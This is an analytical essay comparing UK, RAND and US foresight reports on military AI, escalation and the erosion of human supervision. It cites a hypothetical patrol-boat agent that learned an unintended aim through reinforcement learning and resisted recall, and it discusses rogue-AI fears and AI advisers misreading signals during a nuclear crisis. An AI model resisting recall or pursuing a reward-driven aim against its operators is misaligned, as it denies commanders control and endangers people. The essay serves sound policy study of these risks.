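Much of the 2018 edition's material on machines acting alone is in its chapter on the economy, industry and information, where the UK Ministry of Defence describes three stages of machine intelligence. "Assisted intelligence" helps people with tasks, as an autopilot does. With "augmented intelligence", people and machines make decisions together. With "autonomous intelligence", machines think and act for themselves. The ministry reports that many researchers expect this third stage by 2050.

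That date comes from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, in which he argues that people may be unable to control machines more intelligent than themselves. The ministry cites the book for the forecast but concludes instead that there will be less work for which humans are the best choice. NATO's 2025 report used Bresnick's article on China in much the same way, keeping a conclusion but leaving out the reasoning about control.

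The chapter's main passage on AI covers two risks, disruption to jobs and malicious use by "rogue actors", meaning people. The ministry also wrongly describes reinforcement learning as loosely modelled on the neurons of the brain, which is true of neural networks. The error matters because reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and a system trained this way learns to do whatever earns the reward, even if that is not quite what its developers wanted. The agent that would not let the patrol boat go home acquired its aim this way, but the 2018 passage does not mention that this can happen.

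The discussion of banking contains a better warning. The ministry says that automation will probably increase the risk of unintended consequences, and gives the "Flash Crash" of 2010 as an example. US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to the market and to one another. Nobody intended the crash, and most people involved could not have understood it as it happened. Rival forces with automated defences could react to each other in a similar way, but the conflict chapter doesn't use the example.

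At the end of the economic chapter, the ministry lists possible "discontinuities", events that would break a trend. One, listed without explanation, is the "development of singularity", which usually means the point at which AI improves too quickly for people to follow or direct it. It comes right after "automation-driven fiscal collapse" in a list that also includes a new reserve currency and the sudden closure of trade routes.

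### How supervision could recede

In the conflict chapter, the UK Ministry of Defence describes armed forces using combat machines under close human supervision at first. As confidence in the machines grows, it says, commanders may supervise them less closely, and forces that can afford to will eventually send machines in before people. It thinks some armed machines might engage targets without human intervention. Automated submarines could attack any vessel that enters a set area, and machines in cities could clear buildings room by room, firing either automatically or on an operator's command.

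This is a good description of how a force could lose supervision through a series of small steps, without ever deciding to give it up. But "confidence" can be misplaced. A unit that has seen a machine perform well on fifty patrols in open desert may trust it in a crowded market, where those patrols are poor evidence. The ministry does not say what tests a machine should pass before it moves further from its supervisors.

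Global Strategic Trends says that because a machine has no fear, fatigue or anger, it might respond more rationally than a soldier and comply better with the laws of war. It also says that a badly designed and poorly supervised machine might follow bad rules dogmatically and cause unjustifiable deaths. It cites no evidence for either claim. Both could be true of the same machine. For example, a sentry gun cannot panic, but it would still fire on a farmer with a spade if its rule did not distinguish him from a soldier with a rifle.

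The 2018 edition also warns that an enemy could detonate a nuclear weapon at high altitude, producing an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area. The effects on automated systems could be catastrophic. Military equipment might be hardened against the pulse, but civilian equipment would be badly affected. An armed force that relies on civilian networks to supervise its machines could therefore lose contact with them even if the machines survive.

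Policy may be less able to decide these questions than the executive summary suggests. A government can refuse to buy a weapon that works, but the conflict chapter mentions ships whose defences against incoming missiles are already automatic because people could not work out a response in time. NATO's 2023 report described the same problem with drone swarms. As attacks get faster, more decisions will leave people too little time to respond, and governments will find it much harder to require human approval, even though they will still formally be able to.

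The sentence about policy is also easy to miss, because it comes under the heading "Greater automation and an increasingly diverse workforce", after points on recruitment and inclusive leadership, rather than under the heading on AI. In the summary's "final thought", the ministry expects people to remain central to decisions but suggests that wars fought by robots could have less room for emotion, passion and chance. The Flash Crash is a reason to doubt that robots would reduce the role of chance, since machines that interact in unforeseen ways can increase it.

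### Speed, false alarms and delegated command

The 2018 edition has two passages on speed that are stronger when read together. In the first, the UK Ministry of Defence says that fast weapons such as hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, leave less time to work out whether an attack is under way and how to respond. This raises the risk of miscalculation, "such as retaliation in response to a false alert". It may also become harder to tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one, which makes a nuclear response more likely. The danger in this passage comes from the speed of the weapons, not from AI.

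Three pages later, the report gives the same shortage of time as a reason to use AI. The ministry considers it plausible that some countries will delegate defence against hypersonic missiles to an AI system. Others might let AI command wider operations with automated ships, aircraft and land vehicles, hoping for an overwhelming advantage.

Neither passage considers what happens when the false alert reaches the AI. Suppose a radar fault shows a missile that does not exist. An officer with ten minutes to spare might notice that no other sensor has detected it. An AI system with authority only to intercept missiles would waste some interceptors, but one with authority over wider operations might attack the supposed launch site, causing accidental escalation. The ministry's distinction between delegating a defence and delegating command is very important for controllability because the scope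 of the AI's authority largely determines how much damage one error can do.

Instead of following this up, the ministry speculates about what sort of commander an AI would be. It might disregard human suffering and resort to violence too readily. Or, without ego or nationalism, it might calculate the toll of war better than political leaders and save states from rash decisions. The ministry does not say what would make either outcome more likely, so planners can do little with them. The earlier passage on supervision is more useful because it identifies poor design and insufficient supervision as causes, which a defence ministry can address.

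The ministry also expects AI to run defences in cyberspace that evolve quickly to meet new threats, and attacks that constantly search for weaknesses and develop new methods. A defence that keeps changing is no longer the one its owner tested, a problem that Reding and colleagues later noted in systems that learn after delivery. Attack software that keeps changing could also spread to networks its owner never meant to affect.

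### The fear of a "rogue" AI

The 2018 edition plainly mentions losing control to an AI system once. The UK Ministry of Defence writes that many people are horrified by the idea of AI killing without human oversight, and that some fear a rogue AI "might decide to exterminate or enslave humanity" once machines have any permission to kill. NATO's public reports from 2020 to 2025 contain little that is comparable.

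The ministry attributes the fear to others without giving a source. It neither supports nor answers the fear, so readers cannot tell whether the UK's own planners share it. The report's next sentence is about whether states would accept a ban on autonomous weapons, and the next paragraph is about the salaries of AI developers.

The passage also gives permission to kill a doubtful role. An AI system that had its own aims and could defeat its operators would not need permission. The agent on the patrol boat resisted recall without any authority to fire the gun, and a simple mine can kill without approval though it has no aims. Permission to kill matters mainly because it gives the system access to weapons, so a failure of control does more harm, sooner. That is a good reason for caution, but it differs from the argument the ministry reports.

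### Law, rivalry and the four future worlds

Most of the remedies in the 2018 edition are legal. The UK Ministry of Defence says that if AI becomes advanced enough for use in war, states will need legislation to govern its behaviour and to establish who is responsible when it breaks the law. Clear responsibility might make designers and commanders more careful, but it would not help an operator who has to stop a machine within seconds.

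The ministry finds it hard to imagine every state accepting a ban on autonomous weapons, let alone enforcing one. Talks on AI and automated systems would be difficult because nobody has a clear concept of how forces will use them, and because states do not want to give up an advantage in a new technology.

The ministry's example is the Tallinn Manuals, two studies in which international experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. In its view, the drafting showed that states will usually promise to use a new technology lawfully but will not explain how they will use it, partly for operational security. This would be a serious problem for AI weapons. If a government promised that a person approves every strike, its rivals could not check the promise without seeing how the system works, which the government wants to hide.

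The ministry points out that private companies already operate some military equipment and often sell to several governments, so one company could supply essential capabilities to both sides in a war. If both sides used the same AI software, a single flaw might affect both, and the company might be the only one able to fix it.

At the end of the conflict chapter, the ministry compares the possible effect of AI and robotics on warfare with that of radio and aviation. It concludes that policymaking, norms, and "permissions and authorities" (the rules on who may approve what) will have to change with the technology, or the UK and others will risk losing the initiative to competitors. The ministry does not say that these rules should be loosened, but the only danger it mentions is falling behind, so an official who took the advice seriously would probably look for approvals to remove.

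The four "future worlds" support a similar reading. They differ in whether states or other groups hold most of the power, and whether those groups cooperate or compete. In the "multilateral" world, states cooperate and have little incentive to turn civilian technology into weapons. In the "network of actors", companies and large cities share power with states, and new technology develops faster than international law. In the "multipolar" world, rival blocs of states dominate, and ethical concerns constrain innovation less. In the "fragmented" world, everyone competes and turns technology into weapons wherever doing so is useful.

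In all four worlds, the ministry is concerned with whether people choose to restrain the technology, and it assumes the technology will do as they choose. The fragmented world comes closest to an exception because governance of autonomy there is weak, but the consequence the ministry describes is greater inequality. In the multipolar world, the ministry expects states to find it easier to handle the disruption from AI and automation within their own blocs, contrary to the usual assumption that rivalry makes AI harder to manage. This may be right for jobs and information, but it would not help in a crisis between two blocs.

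### AI in the 2024 summary

In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence considered the risk of war between states likely to remain low, though not implausible. In 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it described full-scale conflict "with worldwide ramifications" as plausible. This makes the controllability of weapons more important, since forces are more likely to use them against a capable enemy that will try to disrupt them.

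The summary's main warning about AI is that regulation may struggle to keep pace with it, "presenting a growing risk to individuals and societies". Its remedy is for governments and societies to stay agile. Governments can lose control of AI in this sense even if every system does exactly what its operator wants. A company may have perfect control of its recruitment software and still use it to reject applicants unfairly. Better regulation would help those applicants, but it would help the crew of a warship only if it covered military systems, which civilian rules often exempt.

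On conflict, the ministry warns that defence spending and new technology could increase the risk of miscalculation. It adds that technological shocks could spread quickly through a connected world, and that institutions meant to prevent escalation may become less effective as states mix diplomatic, information, military and economic pressure. Both developments could involve AI, but the summary does not mention it in either case. Nor does it explain how a new technology would lead someone to miscalculate, although the 2018 chapter did so for fast missiles.

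The summary of the cyberspace chapter has the same gap. The ministry expects AI and machine learning to extend what people can do in cyberspace, and cyberattacks to become a larger part of competition and conflict. But the summary does not connect these two expectations or mention the possibility of an automated attack spreading further than the attacker intended.

In the regional summaries, the ministry suggests that East Asian states may turn to automation to make up for ageing and shrinking populations. This motive is separate from seeking an advantage over a rival, and it would apply to armies as well as factories. A country with too few recruits to crew its ships may also have too few to supervise the machines that replace the crews.

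In Global Strategic Trends, the words "control" and "unpredictable" usually refer to things other than the behaviour of AI systems. The ministry notes that digital technology could extend governments' ability to "monitor and control their populations", and that Russia "could become more unpredictable". Its "big questions" include how fast technology will progress and, perhaps more importantly, how people, societies and states will adapt. Whether people will be able to foresee what a given AI system does is not one of them.

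### The five scenarios

The 2024 edition keeps the four future worlds and adds five "pathways", or stories of how the present could lead to different world orders. In the official short version, the UK Ministry of Defence gives each pathway a list of "watchpoints", signs that the world may be heading that way. AI does not appear by name in any of the five lists.

Three of the pathways include rules for technology. In the first, states reach a global agreement on technology regulation. In the third, China leads in setting technology standards, and in the fifth, a network of companies takes over regulation as governments fail. The ministry uses technology rules as a measure of who holds power. This is reasonable in a study of world order, but the content of the rules also matters. A global agreement that protected patents and ignored autonomous weapons would count as a sign of the first pathway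 but would not make military AI more controllable.

In the first pathway, "Existential threats drive a new multilateral accommodation", states are pushed to cooperate by climate change, organised crime, a new pandemic, disruption to satellites and the spread of "weapons of mass effect". AI could conceivably belong to the last group, since the ministry discussed its use in conflict under that heading in 2018. Otherwise AI is not among the threats that bring rivals together, although technology regulation is one sign that they are cooperating.

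In the fourth pathway, trade wars and failed arms control talks lead to a devastating regional war. The watchpoints include a rise in military incidents, and the ministry asks whether nuclear weapons will still deter war when more actors have power and new weapons are spreading. The war results from competition and declining trust between states. This pathway would be the natural place to cover AI and escalation, since an incident caused by a malfunctioning machine would fit easily, but planners who want to study a failure of control would have to add it themselves.

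### The ministry's own use of LLMs

The UK Ministry of Defence says the team that produced the 2024 edition used AI to review literature, received approval to test LLMs during the work, and always cross-checked the results. The account of the method omits which models the team tried, what it asked them to do and how many errors it found, so it is hard to know how much the test affected the contents. The LLMs were probably a small part of the effort, since the edition also drew on more than 60 research papers and contact with over 10,000 people.

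Cross-checking is a simple form of human supervision, and it suits foresight well because an analyst who doubts a paragraph can spend an afternoon checking it. The team would have learned that LLMs make mistakes people can catch, but it would have learned little about supervision under pressure, when an officer has a minute to decide and nine other alerts are waiting.

### What changed between the editions

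The differences are clearest when the two executive summaries are set side by side.

| Subject | 2018 summary | 2024 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of lethal force | A decision for policy, not technology | No mention |
| Rules for AI | Allies need a technical, legal and ethical framework | Regulation may not keep pace |
| Arms control | Needs to adapt to the use of AI in conflict | Remains a major lever of power, which technology will transform |
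| New technology and miscalculation | No mention | Investment in new technology could increase the risk |
| Competition | Poor understanding of AI could give rivals an advantage | Technological leadership is one of six areas of national power |

The 2024 edition gives less prominence than the 2018 edition to control of armed machines and more to governments' ability to regulate AI. Its summary also adds escalation through new technology, but in terms so general that they could refer to missiles as easily as to AI. Some of these changes may reflect the edition's long preparation. Public debate about AI had also shifted by 2024 towards regulation and the effects of chatbots on work and information, and a report for the whole of government would naturally follow that debate.

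The 2018 edition has no developed view of controllability. Its relevant passages are scattered over several chapters, under headings such as workforce and precision strike, and the ministry never connects them. But they give a planner specific things to work on, including a decision about human approval, a process that reduces supervision, and a false alert that leads to retaliation. The 2024 summary gives a planner good reasons to worry about regulation and miscalculation, but does not indicate which decisions about military AI would make either problem worse.

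## The UK's follow-on papers on future operations and military AI

In a 2015 paper, the UK Ministry of Defence expected Western armed forces to insist that people keep deciding which targets an automated system attacks. In the paper's replacement, published in March 2026, the ministry expects that if AI proves better than people, the human role will shrink to starting the system, and in some circumstances may disappear. Both papers turn the broad trends of *Global Strategic Trends* into guidance for the officials who decide what ships, aircraft and units Britain should have. The first builds on the fifth edition and the second on the seventh. They discuss actual weapons and commanders more directly than *Global Strategic Trends* does. But officials designing a force want to know what AI will let them and their enemies do, and both papers cover that far more fully than how to keep AI under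 control.

### Automated systems in the 2015 paper

The ministry stopped collecting evidence for *Future Operating Environment 2035* on 30 November 2014. The paper does not use the phrase "artificial intelligence". It refers to "remote and automated systems", and the ministry explains in a footnote that remote systems and automated systems are different. A planner can infer little about control from distance alone, since a pilot may fly a remote aircraft by hand from another continent, while an automated gun may stand next to its crew.

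The ministry expected commanders to hold back from automated systems at first, then to use them routinely as the systems became more advanced and more trusted. It wrote that the "level and nature of human control" would be key, but did not specify a level. It predicted that "Western militaries are likely to insist on humans continuing to make decisions" about engaging targets, but warned that some adversaries might not accept the same legal and ethical limits.

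This contrast runs through the paper and makes human approval look like a handicap. The ministry expected law and ethics to restrict the use of automated systems more than the technology itself would. The paper ends with an essay from the viewpoint of a commander in 2035, who worries that law, policy and ethics might lag behind technology, "thereby constraining the employment of cutting-edge technology". A lawyer would probably worry about the opposite, that forces would use new weapons before anyone had worked out the rules.

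The paper's most original point about escalation is that the threshold for using force could change if machines take the risks, because fewer soldiers would die and the public might object less. This danger does not depend on any failure of control, since a government chooses to fight and its machines obey. The essay returns to the idea, but there the ministry includes automated weapons that help lower the threshold in a list of developments that "may ease the task in hand".

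The ministry also warned that commanders with less time to respond would be more likely to miscalculate. It blamed the shortage of time on an interconnected world and social media, and proposed to remedy it with a better understanding of the people and places involved. It gave the example of an incoming ballistic missile that might be carrying a nuclear warhead, and asked how Britain should respond. It did not discuss whether a machine should have any part in that decision.

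Two other passages are more useful for controllability, although neither is about automated weapons. In one, the ministry warned that malicious software or tampered components could make systems malfunction without anyone noticing the attack. In the other, it wanted forces to keep "reversionary modes", older ways of working when technology fails, and to practise them in exercises. This is a remedy for malfunction, because a captain who suspects that the software steering the patrol boats has gone wrong will be much more willing to switch it off if the crew can still patrol the strait without it.

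The paper also distinguishes expensive automated systems that can do many jobs from cheap ones built for one or two. The ministry compared them on cost and speed of development, but the difference also matters for control. Engineers can test a mine-hunting drone against most of the situations it will face, which would be much harder to do for a machine meant to replace a crewed warship.

### AI in command in the 2026 paper

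By 2026 the ministry sees AI as central to war. It expects AI to become a core part of military decision-making, and writes that an evolution from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to "artificial super intelligence" is feasible by 2040. It doesn't define either term, even in the glossary. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them.

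The main passage on control describes a shift from a person *in* the loop to one *on* the loop, who watches and can step in. If AI "verifiably outperforms humans", the ministry writes, this shift will extend to "human-starting-the-loop", and "may even reach a position of human-out-of-the-loop". The ministry does not explain "human-starting-the-loop", but the example of the strait suggests a possible meaning. An operator in the loop would confirm every warning shot, while one on the loop would let the boats fire unless there was a reason to stop them. An operator who only starts the loop would send out thirty boats and not learn what they had done until the end of the day.

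The value of "verifiably" as a safeguard depends on the task, the conditions and who does the checking. Software might identify ships better than any officer in ten thousand trials and still fail when an enemy feeds it false signals, a kind of attack the ministry expects. Skill also doesn't make a system controllable. The agent in the earlier example that would not leave the frigate was very good at following ships, and that skill made it harder to recall.

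In 2018 the ministry treated human approval of lethal force as a matter for policy, not technology. In the 2026 passage, the need for approval depends on how well the technology performs. The ministry is describing what many countries may do, not what Britain intends. It adds that by 2040 AI will have required new approaches to human–machine teaming and to ethics, but does not describe any.

The ministry also expects scattered units to rely on "AI-enabled mission command" to operate partly or fully independently when communications are poor. In mission command, a commander sets the aim and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. The phrase could mean that AI advises a human subordinate or that it replaces one. In the second case, AI would have the most freedom when nobody could call it back, and an enemy could cause this by jamming the radio. Human subordinates can often guess when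 a changed situation has made their orders pointless, because they share their commander's training and know something of the politics. A force that gave AI the same freedom would need evidence that the AI could do this too.

Decision times are much shorter than in the 2015 paper. The ministry expects connected systems to cut decision cycles "from minutes to seconds", and proposes "augmented decision support" to keep people from being overloaded. NATO's scientists similarly proposed smarter autonomy in 2023 for operators with too much to watch. But the ministry also predicts that enemies will seek surprise by deceiving sensors and exploiting "automated decision loops". The software that helps an overloaded officer would therefore be a target, and the officer would have only seconds to notice that its advice had changed.

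The ministry says little here about humans losing control to an AI system. The closest it comes is a picture caption, "Artificial super intelligence: challenging human control and public trust in the future of warfare", and the accompanying paragraph does not explain how such a system would challenge control. Superintelligence appears again in the list of unlikely events with grave consequences, but there the ministry is worried about who owns it. It imagines that superintelligence replaces AGI and is "differentially adopted", meaning that some actors have it and others do not. For events on this list, the ministry advises force designers to make contingency plans or consciously accept the risk of having none.

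### How the 2026 paper connects AI with escalation

The ministry's bluntest warning, in its entry on autonomous and uncrewed systems, is that drone swarms, weapons that act alone and AI that advises commanders "could overmatch human control over pre-conflict escalation management". Leaders and commanders would then lose control while trying to stop a crisis from becoming a war. This would be a more serious loss of supervision than NATO's 2023 example of drone defence, because it could happen before any war has begun.

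The sentence groups systems that would cause different kinds of trouble. A swarm may act too fast for a commander to follow, while a decision-support system may leave the commander plenty of time but give advice that is persuasive and wrong. The ministry offers neither of the remedies these problems call for. Limits on when the swarm may fire would help with the first, but the second needs officers who know how the software fails and feel able to overrule it.

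Its account of false threats is harder to follow. The ministry reasons that poisoned data or sabotage could make AI report threats that do not exist, and that people might then distrust AI, which could weaken communication between rivals and lead to "premature reaction" and "inadvertent escalations". The step about distrust is weak, because an officer who doubts an alarm may wait and check it, which makes a mistaken attack less likely. Distrust would be more dangerous if leaders had no other source of warning and assumed the worst. Too much trust in a false alarm seems at least as dangerous, and the ministry gives it less attention.

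A better point in the same passage is that if both sides use AI to deceive each other's AI, it will be hard to tell whether a person, a machine or a mixed team made a decision. Suppose a patrol boat fires on the frigate. The frigate's government will want to know whether anyone ordered the shot, because a software fault calls for a protest and a deliberate attack may call for much more. If it cannot tell, it may treat an accident as an attack.

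The ministry also describes a danger that can arise without any system failing. "Autonomous logistics swarms, commercial space constellations and civilian AI agents" may produce effects that look just like preparations for an attack. This is the paper's only mention of AI agents. If the agents of a dozen shipping companies responded to rising insurance prices by sending their tankers away from the strait overnight, the foreign navy might conclude that someone was clearing the area for a strike, although every agent had done what its owner wanted. Better control of weapons would not remove this unpredictability, which lies in how rivals will interpret events.

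None of the three lists in the paper's "key takeaways" mentions escalation, miscalculation or human control of AI. The "good bets", which force designers are supposed to address directly, include weapons that are "more autonomous, precise, rapid and remote" and the "seamless integration" of human and machine decisions. An official who read only the takeaways would learn that more autonomy is coming, but not that the ministry thinks it could put a crisis beyond human control.

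### What changed between the two papers

| Question | *Future Operating Environment 2035* (2015) | *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses control? | Nobody, in the passages on automated weapons; commanders have less time | People trying to manage a crisis before war begins |
| What is the cause? | Fast-moving events; hidden cyberattacks; adversaries with fewer limits | Swarms, decision-support systems and autonomous weapons; poisoned data; signals that are hard to read |
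| What is the consequence? | Miscalculation; readier use of force; indiscriminate attacks by others | Premature reaction; miscalculation; unintended escalation |
| What is the remedy? | People decide on targets; better understanding; fallback methods | Decision support; AI that counters enemy AI; older systems kept in use |

The 2026 paper explains much more fully how AI could contribute to a war that nobody wanted. It makes less progress on remedies, and in one respect it goes backwards, because it drops the prediction that Western forces will insist on human decisions. It also drops the claim that adversaries will use automated weapons with fewer scruples. In the new section on law, the ministry says that adversaries exploit legal ambiguity to restrict what other states can do, and that AI and autonomous systems raise unresolved questions of accountability.

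The omission leaves force designers with less guidance, although it does not mean that the ministry has abandoned human approval. In 2015 the designer of an armed drone could assume that a person would approve each attack, so the drone needed a radio link that could survive jamming and a console that gave its operator enough information to refuse. A designer who relies on the 2026 paper cannot tell whether to pay for either.

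Keeping older systems in service could help in much the same way as the fallback methods of 2015. The ministry values them mainly because they may still work when an enemy blocks satellites or networks. They would also let a commander switch off a misbehaving AI system, but the ministry does not make that connection. Using AI to detect and deceive enemy AI is riskier. It may protect British forces, but the enemy can no longer predict what its deceived system will do, and that system may be armed.

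### RAND Europe's study of strategic risks

Between the two papers, in March 2024, the ministry's Defence AI & Autonomy Unit and the Foreign Office commissioned a broader study from RAND Europe, the European arm of the US institute RAND. In *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) looked at how military AI could affect relations between states, because most earlier research concerned either the battlefield or civilian AI safety.

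RAND had one month to produce *Strategic competition in the age of AI*. According to the project page, the team reviewed about 200 sources from a longlist of 1,500 and interviewed more than 50 people from governments, the UN, NATO, AI companies, the defence industry, universities and campaign groups. It also drew on seven workshops or webinars and two parliamentary inquiries, and refined its framework with the two departments that had commissioned the work. The range of people is wide for such a short project, but the paper records expert concerns without testing them. Black and colleagues list "deep uncertainty" about AI's effects among their main findings, and want the government to revise priorities as evidence improves.

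The framework starts with what AI does to a single country. It separates a country's potential for advantage, such as its economy and military equipment, from its ability to turn that potential into results through good strategy and clear signals to others. It then considers different types of actor and the whole range of relations from alliance to nuclear war. From this, Black and colleagues select ten priority issues:

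- economic disruption and economic warfare;
- manipulated information, such as deepfakes;
- changes to the productivity, size and lethality of armed forces;
- weaker international rules and institutions;
- repression that uses AI, and the export of the tools for it;
- stronger non-state groups, for example with biological weapons;
- changes in the balance between attack and defence;
- effects on escalation;
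- effects on nuclear weapons;
- AGI and "non-alignment".

They grade each issue by the harm it could do. A *significant* issue could put a country at a disadvantage in hostile activity short of war, a *severe* one could do so in a conventional war, and a *catastrophic* one could threaten its existence or cause a comparable disaster. The grades do not measure likelihood, so a minister can see from the table how bad each danger could become but cannot decide from the table alone whether to spend more money on deepfakes or on AGI.

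Black and colleagues treat the balance between attack and defence, escalation from crisis to war, and the stability of nuclear deterrence as connected, and name them together among the most pressing risks. If AI makes a surprise attack more likely to succeed, each side has more reason to strike early, and a false alarm becomes more dangerous even if the AI that produced it is no less reliable than before. Black and colleagues also count manipulated information among the most pressing risks, partly because it could "skew military decision making in times of crisis". A fake video, for example, might lead leaders to start a war even if they had full control of their own forces.

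The entry on AGI comes closest to describing loss of control to the system itself. It evidently uses "non-alignment" in the AI research sense, in which a system is aligned if its aims match those of the people it is supposed to serve. The patrol boat's agent was not aligned, because it valued staying in contact more than obeying orders. (In the 2026 paper, "non-alignment" describes India's foreign policy, which is another reason not to rely on word counts.) Black and colleagues write of "potential catastrophic safety and security risks" from any future AGI, although they also complain that debate about AGI and autonomous weapons too often crowds out other subjects. These views are compatible, since a danger can get too much public attention and still belong on a government's list.

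Their remedies fall into three groups. Britain should adopt military AI faster while becoming more resilient to its "hostile or accidental misuse". It should restrict or slow adoption by adversaries, or make it more expensive. It should also help shape international rules, starting with agreed norms and shared learning about risks, and moving later to binding agreements. The proposal most relevant to escalation is for transparency and confidence-building measures with allies such as the United States and competitors such as China. For nuclear and biological risks, Black and colleagues want small groups of countries to act in parallel, without waiting for a global deal.

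Some of these aims conflict. China has less reason to explain how its AI weapons work to a country that is trying to slow their development. Faster adoption can also leave less time for testing. AGI is on the list of risks, but none of the priority actions in the summary specifically addresses it. Confidence-building can reduce the chance that a rival misreads a machine, but it would not stop an AI system from resisting its operators.

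A later RAND chapter, *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, gives more attention to competition over AGI. It covers how an escalating race for advanced AI could threaten peace, and concludes by arguing for the use of both hard and soft power to avoid unintended escalation to war. On this view, AGI could be dangerous before it exists, because a state that expects a rival to build it first may take drastic steps to prevent that.

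### What the 2026 paper took up

The ministry and the RAND team share several concerns, including escalation, deepfakes, stronger non-state groups and very advanced AI. The ministry's passage on civilian systems that look like hostile preparations also fits the RAND framework's focus on signals and perceptions. But these ideas were common by 2026 and the ministry does not cite the study, so the overlap is weak evidence that the study influenced the ministry. The acknowledgements are evidence against this. In 2015 the ministry thanked RAND Europe, the International Committee of the Red Cross and more than a dozen named academics, but its 2026 list, which is incomplete, includes only government, military and alliance bodies.

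Three parts of the study have no real counterpart in the 2026 paper. The ministry mentions superintelligence but not the possibility that such a system's aims might differ from its operators'. It discusses nuclear deterrence at some length without considering how AI might affect it. It also proposes no talks with rivals about AI. This is partly because the Foreign Office wanted help with diplomacy, while the ministry wanted to inform the design of forces.

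The two works disagree, however, on international rules. Black and colleagues make norms of responsible behaviour central to their remedies. The ministry lists a world in which actors respect international law and agree norms for new technology among its unlikely events, alongside general war in space. If the ministry is right, diplomacy will do little to make military AI safer by 2040. Britain would then depend more on what it can do alone, such as testing its systems, limiting what they may attack and ensuring that people can stop them. The ministry's paper gives no advice on these measures, although they are decisions about force design, which is its subject.

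### A civil comparison

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) helps show whether this silence is limited to defence. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science used workshops and scenarios, much as the ministry does, to examine 26 long-term risks to the country, one of which is the use and capability of AI. The AI chapter focuses on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, so it covers the systems most relevant to loss of control.

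The paper does not mention losing control of AI. The closest it comes is the UK Government's warning that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. The dangers it describes are mostly biased results, poisoned training data, lost jobs and misuse by criminals, propagandists and hostile states. It notes that frontier AI might help someone design a biological weapon, and says an AI arms race could make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse. Nearly all of these dangers involve either people misusing a system that works or a system producing bad results because of bad data.

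The omission is harder to excuse than the one in the 2026 paper. A force designer can leave the behaviour of frontier models to other departments, but this chapter is about those models. It also came out a year after a study for two government departments listed AGI and non-alignment as a priority. The chapter's mitigations include the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and advises officials on the risks, but the UK Government does not say what the institute tests for or what officials would do if a model failed.

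## US intelligence outlooks: Global Trends and the annual threat assessments

In January 2017 the National Intelligence Council published a fictional scenario in which AI helps cause a nuclear war. In 2021 it listed "runaway AI" among the threats that could damage life on a global scale. The next edition of *Global Trends*, due in 2025, would have been the first since LLMs came into wide use, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence withheld the draft and closed the group that wrote it. The intelligence agencies still publish a yearly threat assessment, and the 2026 edition has about a page on AI, including two sentences on keeping machines under human control.

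### AI and a nuclear war in the 2017 report

*Global Trends: Paradox of Progress* covers the next five years for an incoming president and the next 20 for planners. The National Intelligence Council spent two years on it, met about 2,500 people in more than 35 countries, and ran simulations in which teams of experts played the main international actors. The council thanked the British defence ministry's think tank, NATO's foresight staff and the director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, so the people behind the main Western foresight series were in contact with one another.

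Most of the report's discussion of AI concerns jobs, but the technology section contains two warnings stronger than anything in NATO's public volumes. The council writes that without regulatory standards, AI "is likely to be inherently dangerous to humans", even if it is less capable than the human mind. It also writes that existential risks from some new technologies "are real, especially in synthetic biology, genome editing, and AI". An existential risk is a danger to the survival of humanity, or something close to it.

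Both warnings attribute the danger to AI itself rather than to a rival using it, but the council does not explain how AI would cause harm. It proposes standards as the remedy, and soon moves from safety standards to standards that let robots from different makers work together, which is an economic matter. It also expects the countries that lead in the technology to set the rules. A government that accepted this would have a reason to race ahead in AI even if its only concern was safety.

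The council is more specific in "Orbits", one of three scenarios. In it, a former US national security adviser looks back from 2032 on a period of great-power rivalry. A Chinese autonomous underwater vehicle collides with a Japanese coastguard ship near disputed islands, and the incident nearly escalates into a wider conflict. The council does not say whether the vehicle malfunctioned.

In 2028 India and Pakistan abandon a water treaty, bombs go off in New Delhi, and both countries mobilise. Cyberattacks then make it hard for either side to understand what is happening, and AI systems that advise military leaders make the crisis worse by mistaking attempts at deterrence for "signs of aggressive intent". One side uses a nuclear weapon, the first use in a conflict since 1945. The United States and China step in, and India and Pakistan narrowly avoid a full nuclear exchange.

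In this story the AI misreads intent, which is harder to judge than whether a shape on a radar screen is a ship. A developer can collect millions of pictures of ships, but there have been very few nuclear crises from which software could learn what a government means when it moves its missiles. The cyberattacks also deprive leaders of the information they would need to check the software's advice. The failure is a malfunction, and loss of supervision may have made it worse, depending on how much time the leaders had. The result is inadvertent escalation, because one side deliberately sends a warning without knowing that the other will read it as preparation for an attack.

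After the war, the great powers agree on confidence-building measures and on limits to "the most unstable escalatory weapon capabilities". These would make a future crisis slower and perhaps less deadly, but they would not directly address the AI advisers that misread the signals unless governments counted such software as a weapon capability. The narrator does not mention an obvious further step, which would be to agree that no nuclear decision may rest on an AI system's reading of the other side's intentions.

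The story is useful because it gives planners a sequence of events to work through. An official could ask at each step what would have stopped the crisis, which is impossible with a general statement that AI may increase risk. The council's own commentary on the scenario is similarly general. The council writes that autonomous systems, hypersonic missiles, cyber operations and weapons against satellites bring "new—and not well understood—escalation dynamics". It also describes good scenarios as "far more art than science", so the story is not evidence that such a war is likely.

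### Speed and escalation in the 2021 report

The National Intelligence Council's next edition, *Global Trends 2040*, came out in March 2021, 20 months before ChatGPT. Its chapter *Technology* describes AI as ranging from "narrow" systems that solve specific problems to AGI, a future system that may match or exceed a person's ability to understand and learn. A chart in the report gives examples of narrow AI, from aircraft autopilots and spam filters to self-driving vehicles, but includes no language models. It also notes that "AGI emergence and capability are unclear", which is uncertainty about how the technology will develop.

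In the same chapter, the National Intelligence Council connects military AI directly with escalation, saying that widespread adoption of AI, "particularly in warfare", increases the risk of "intentional misuse or unintended engagement or escalation". An unintended engagement is an attack that nobody meant to make, so the warning covers accidental escalation. It also applies to adoption by anyone, including the United States. The Council adds that the opaque nature of AI decisions makes unexpected outcomes more likely, and suggests international cooperation on AI whose decision-making is transparent and clear.

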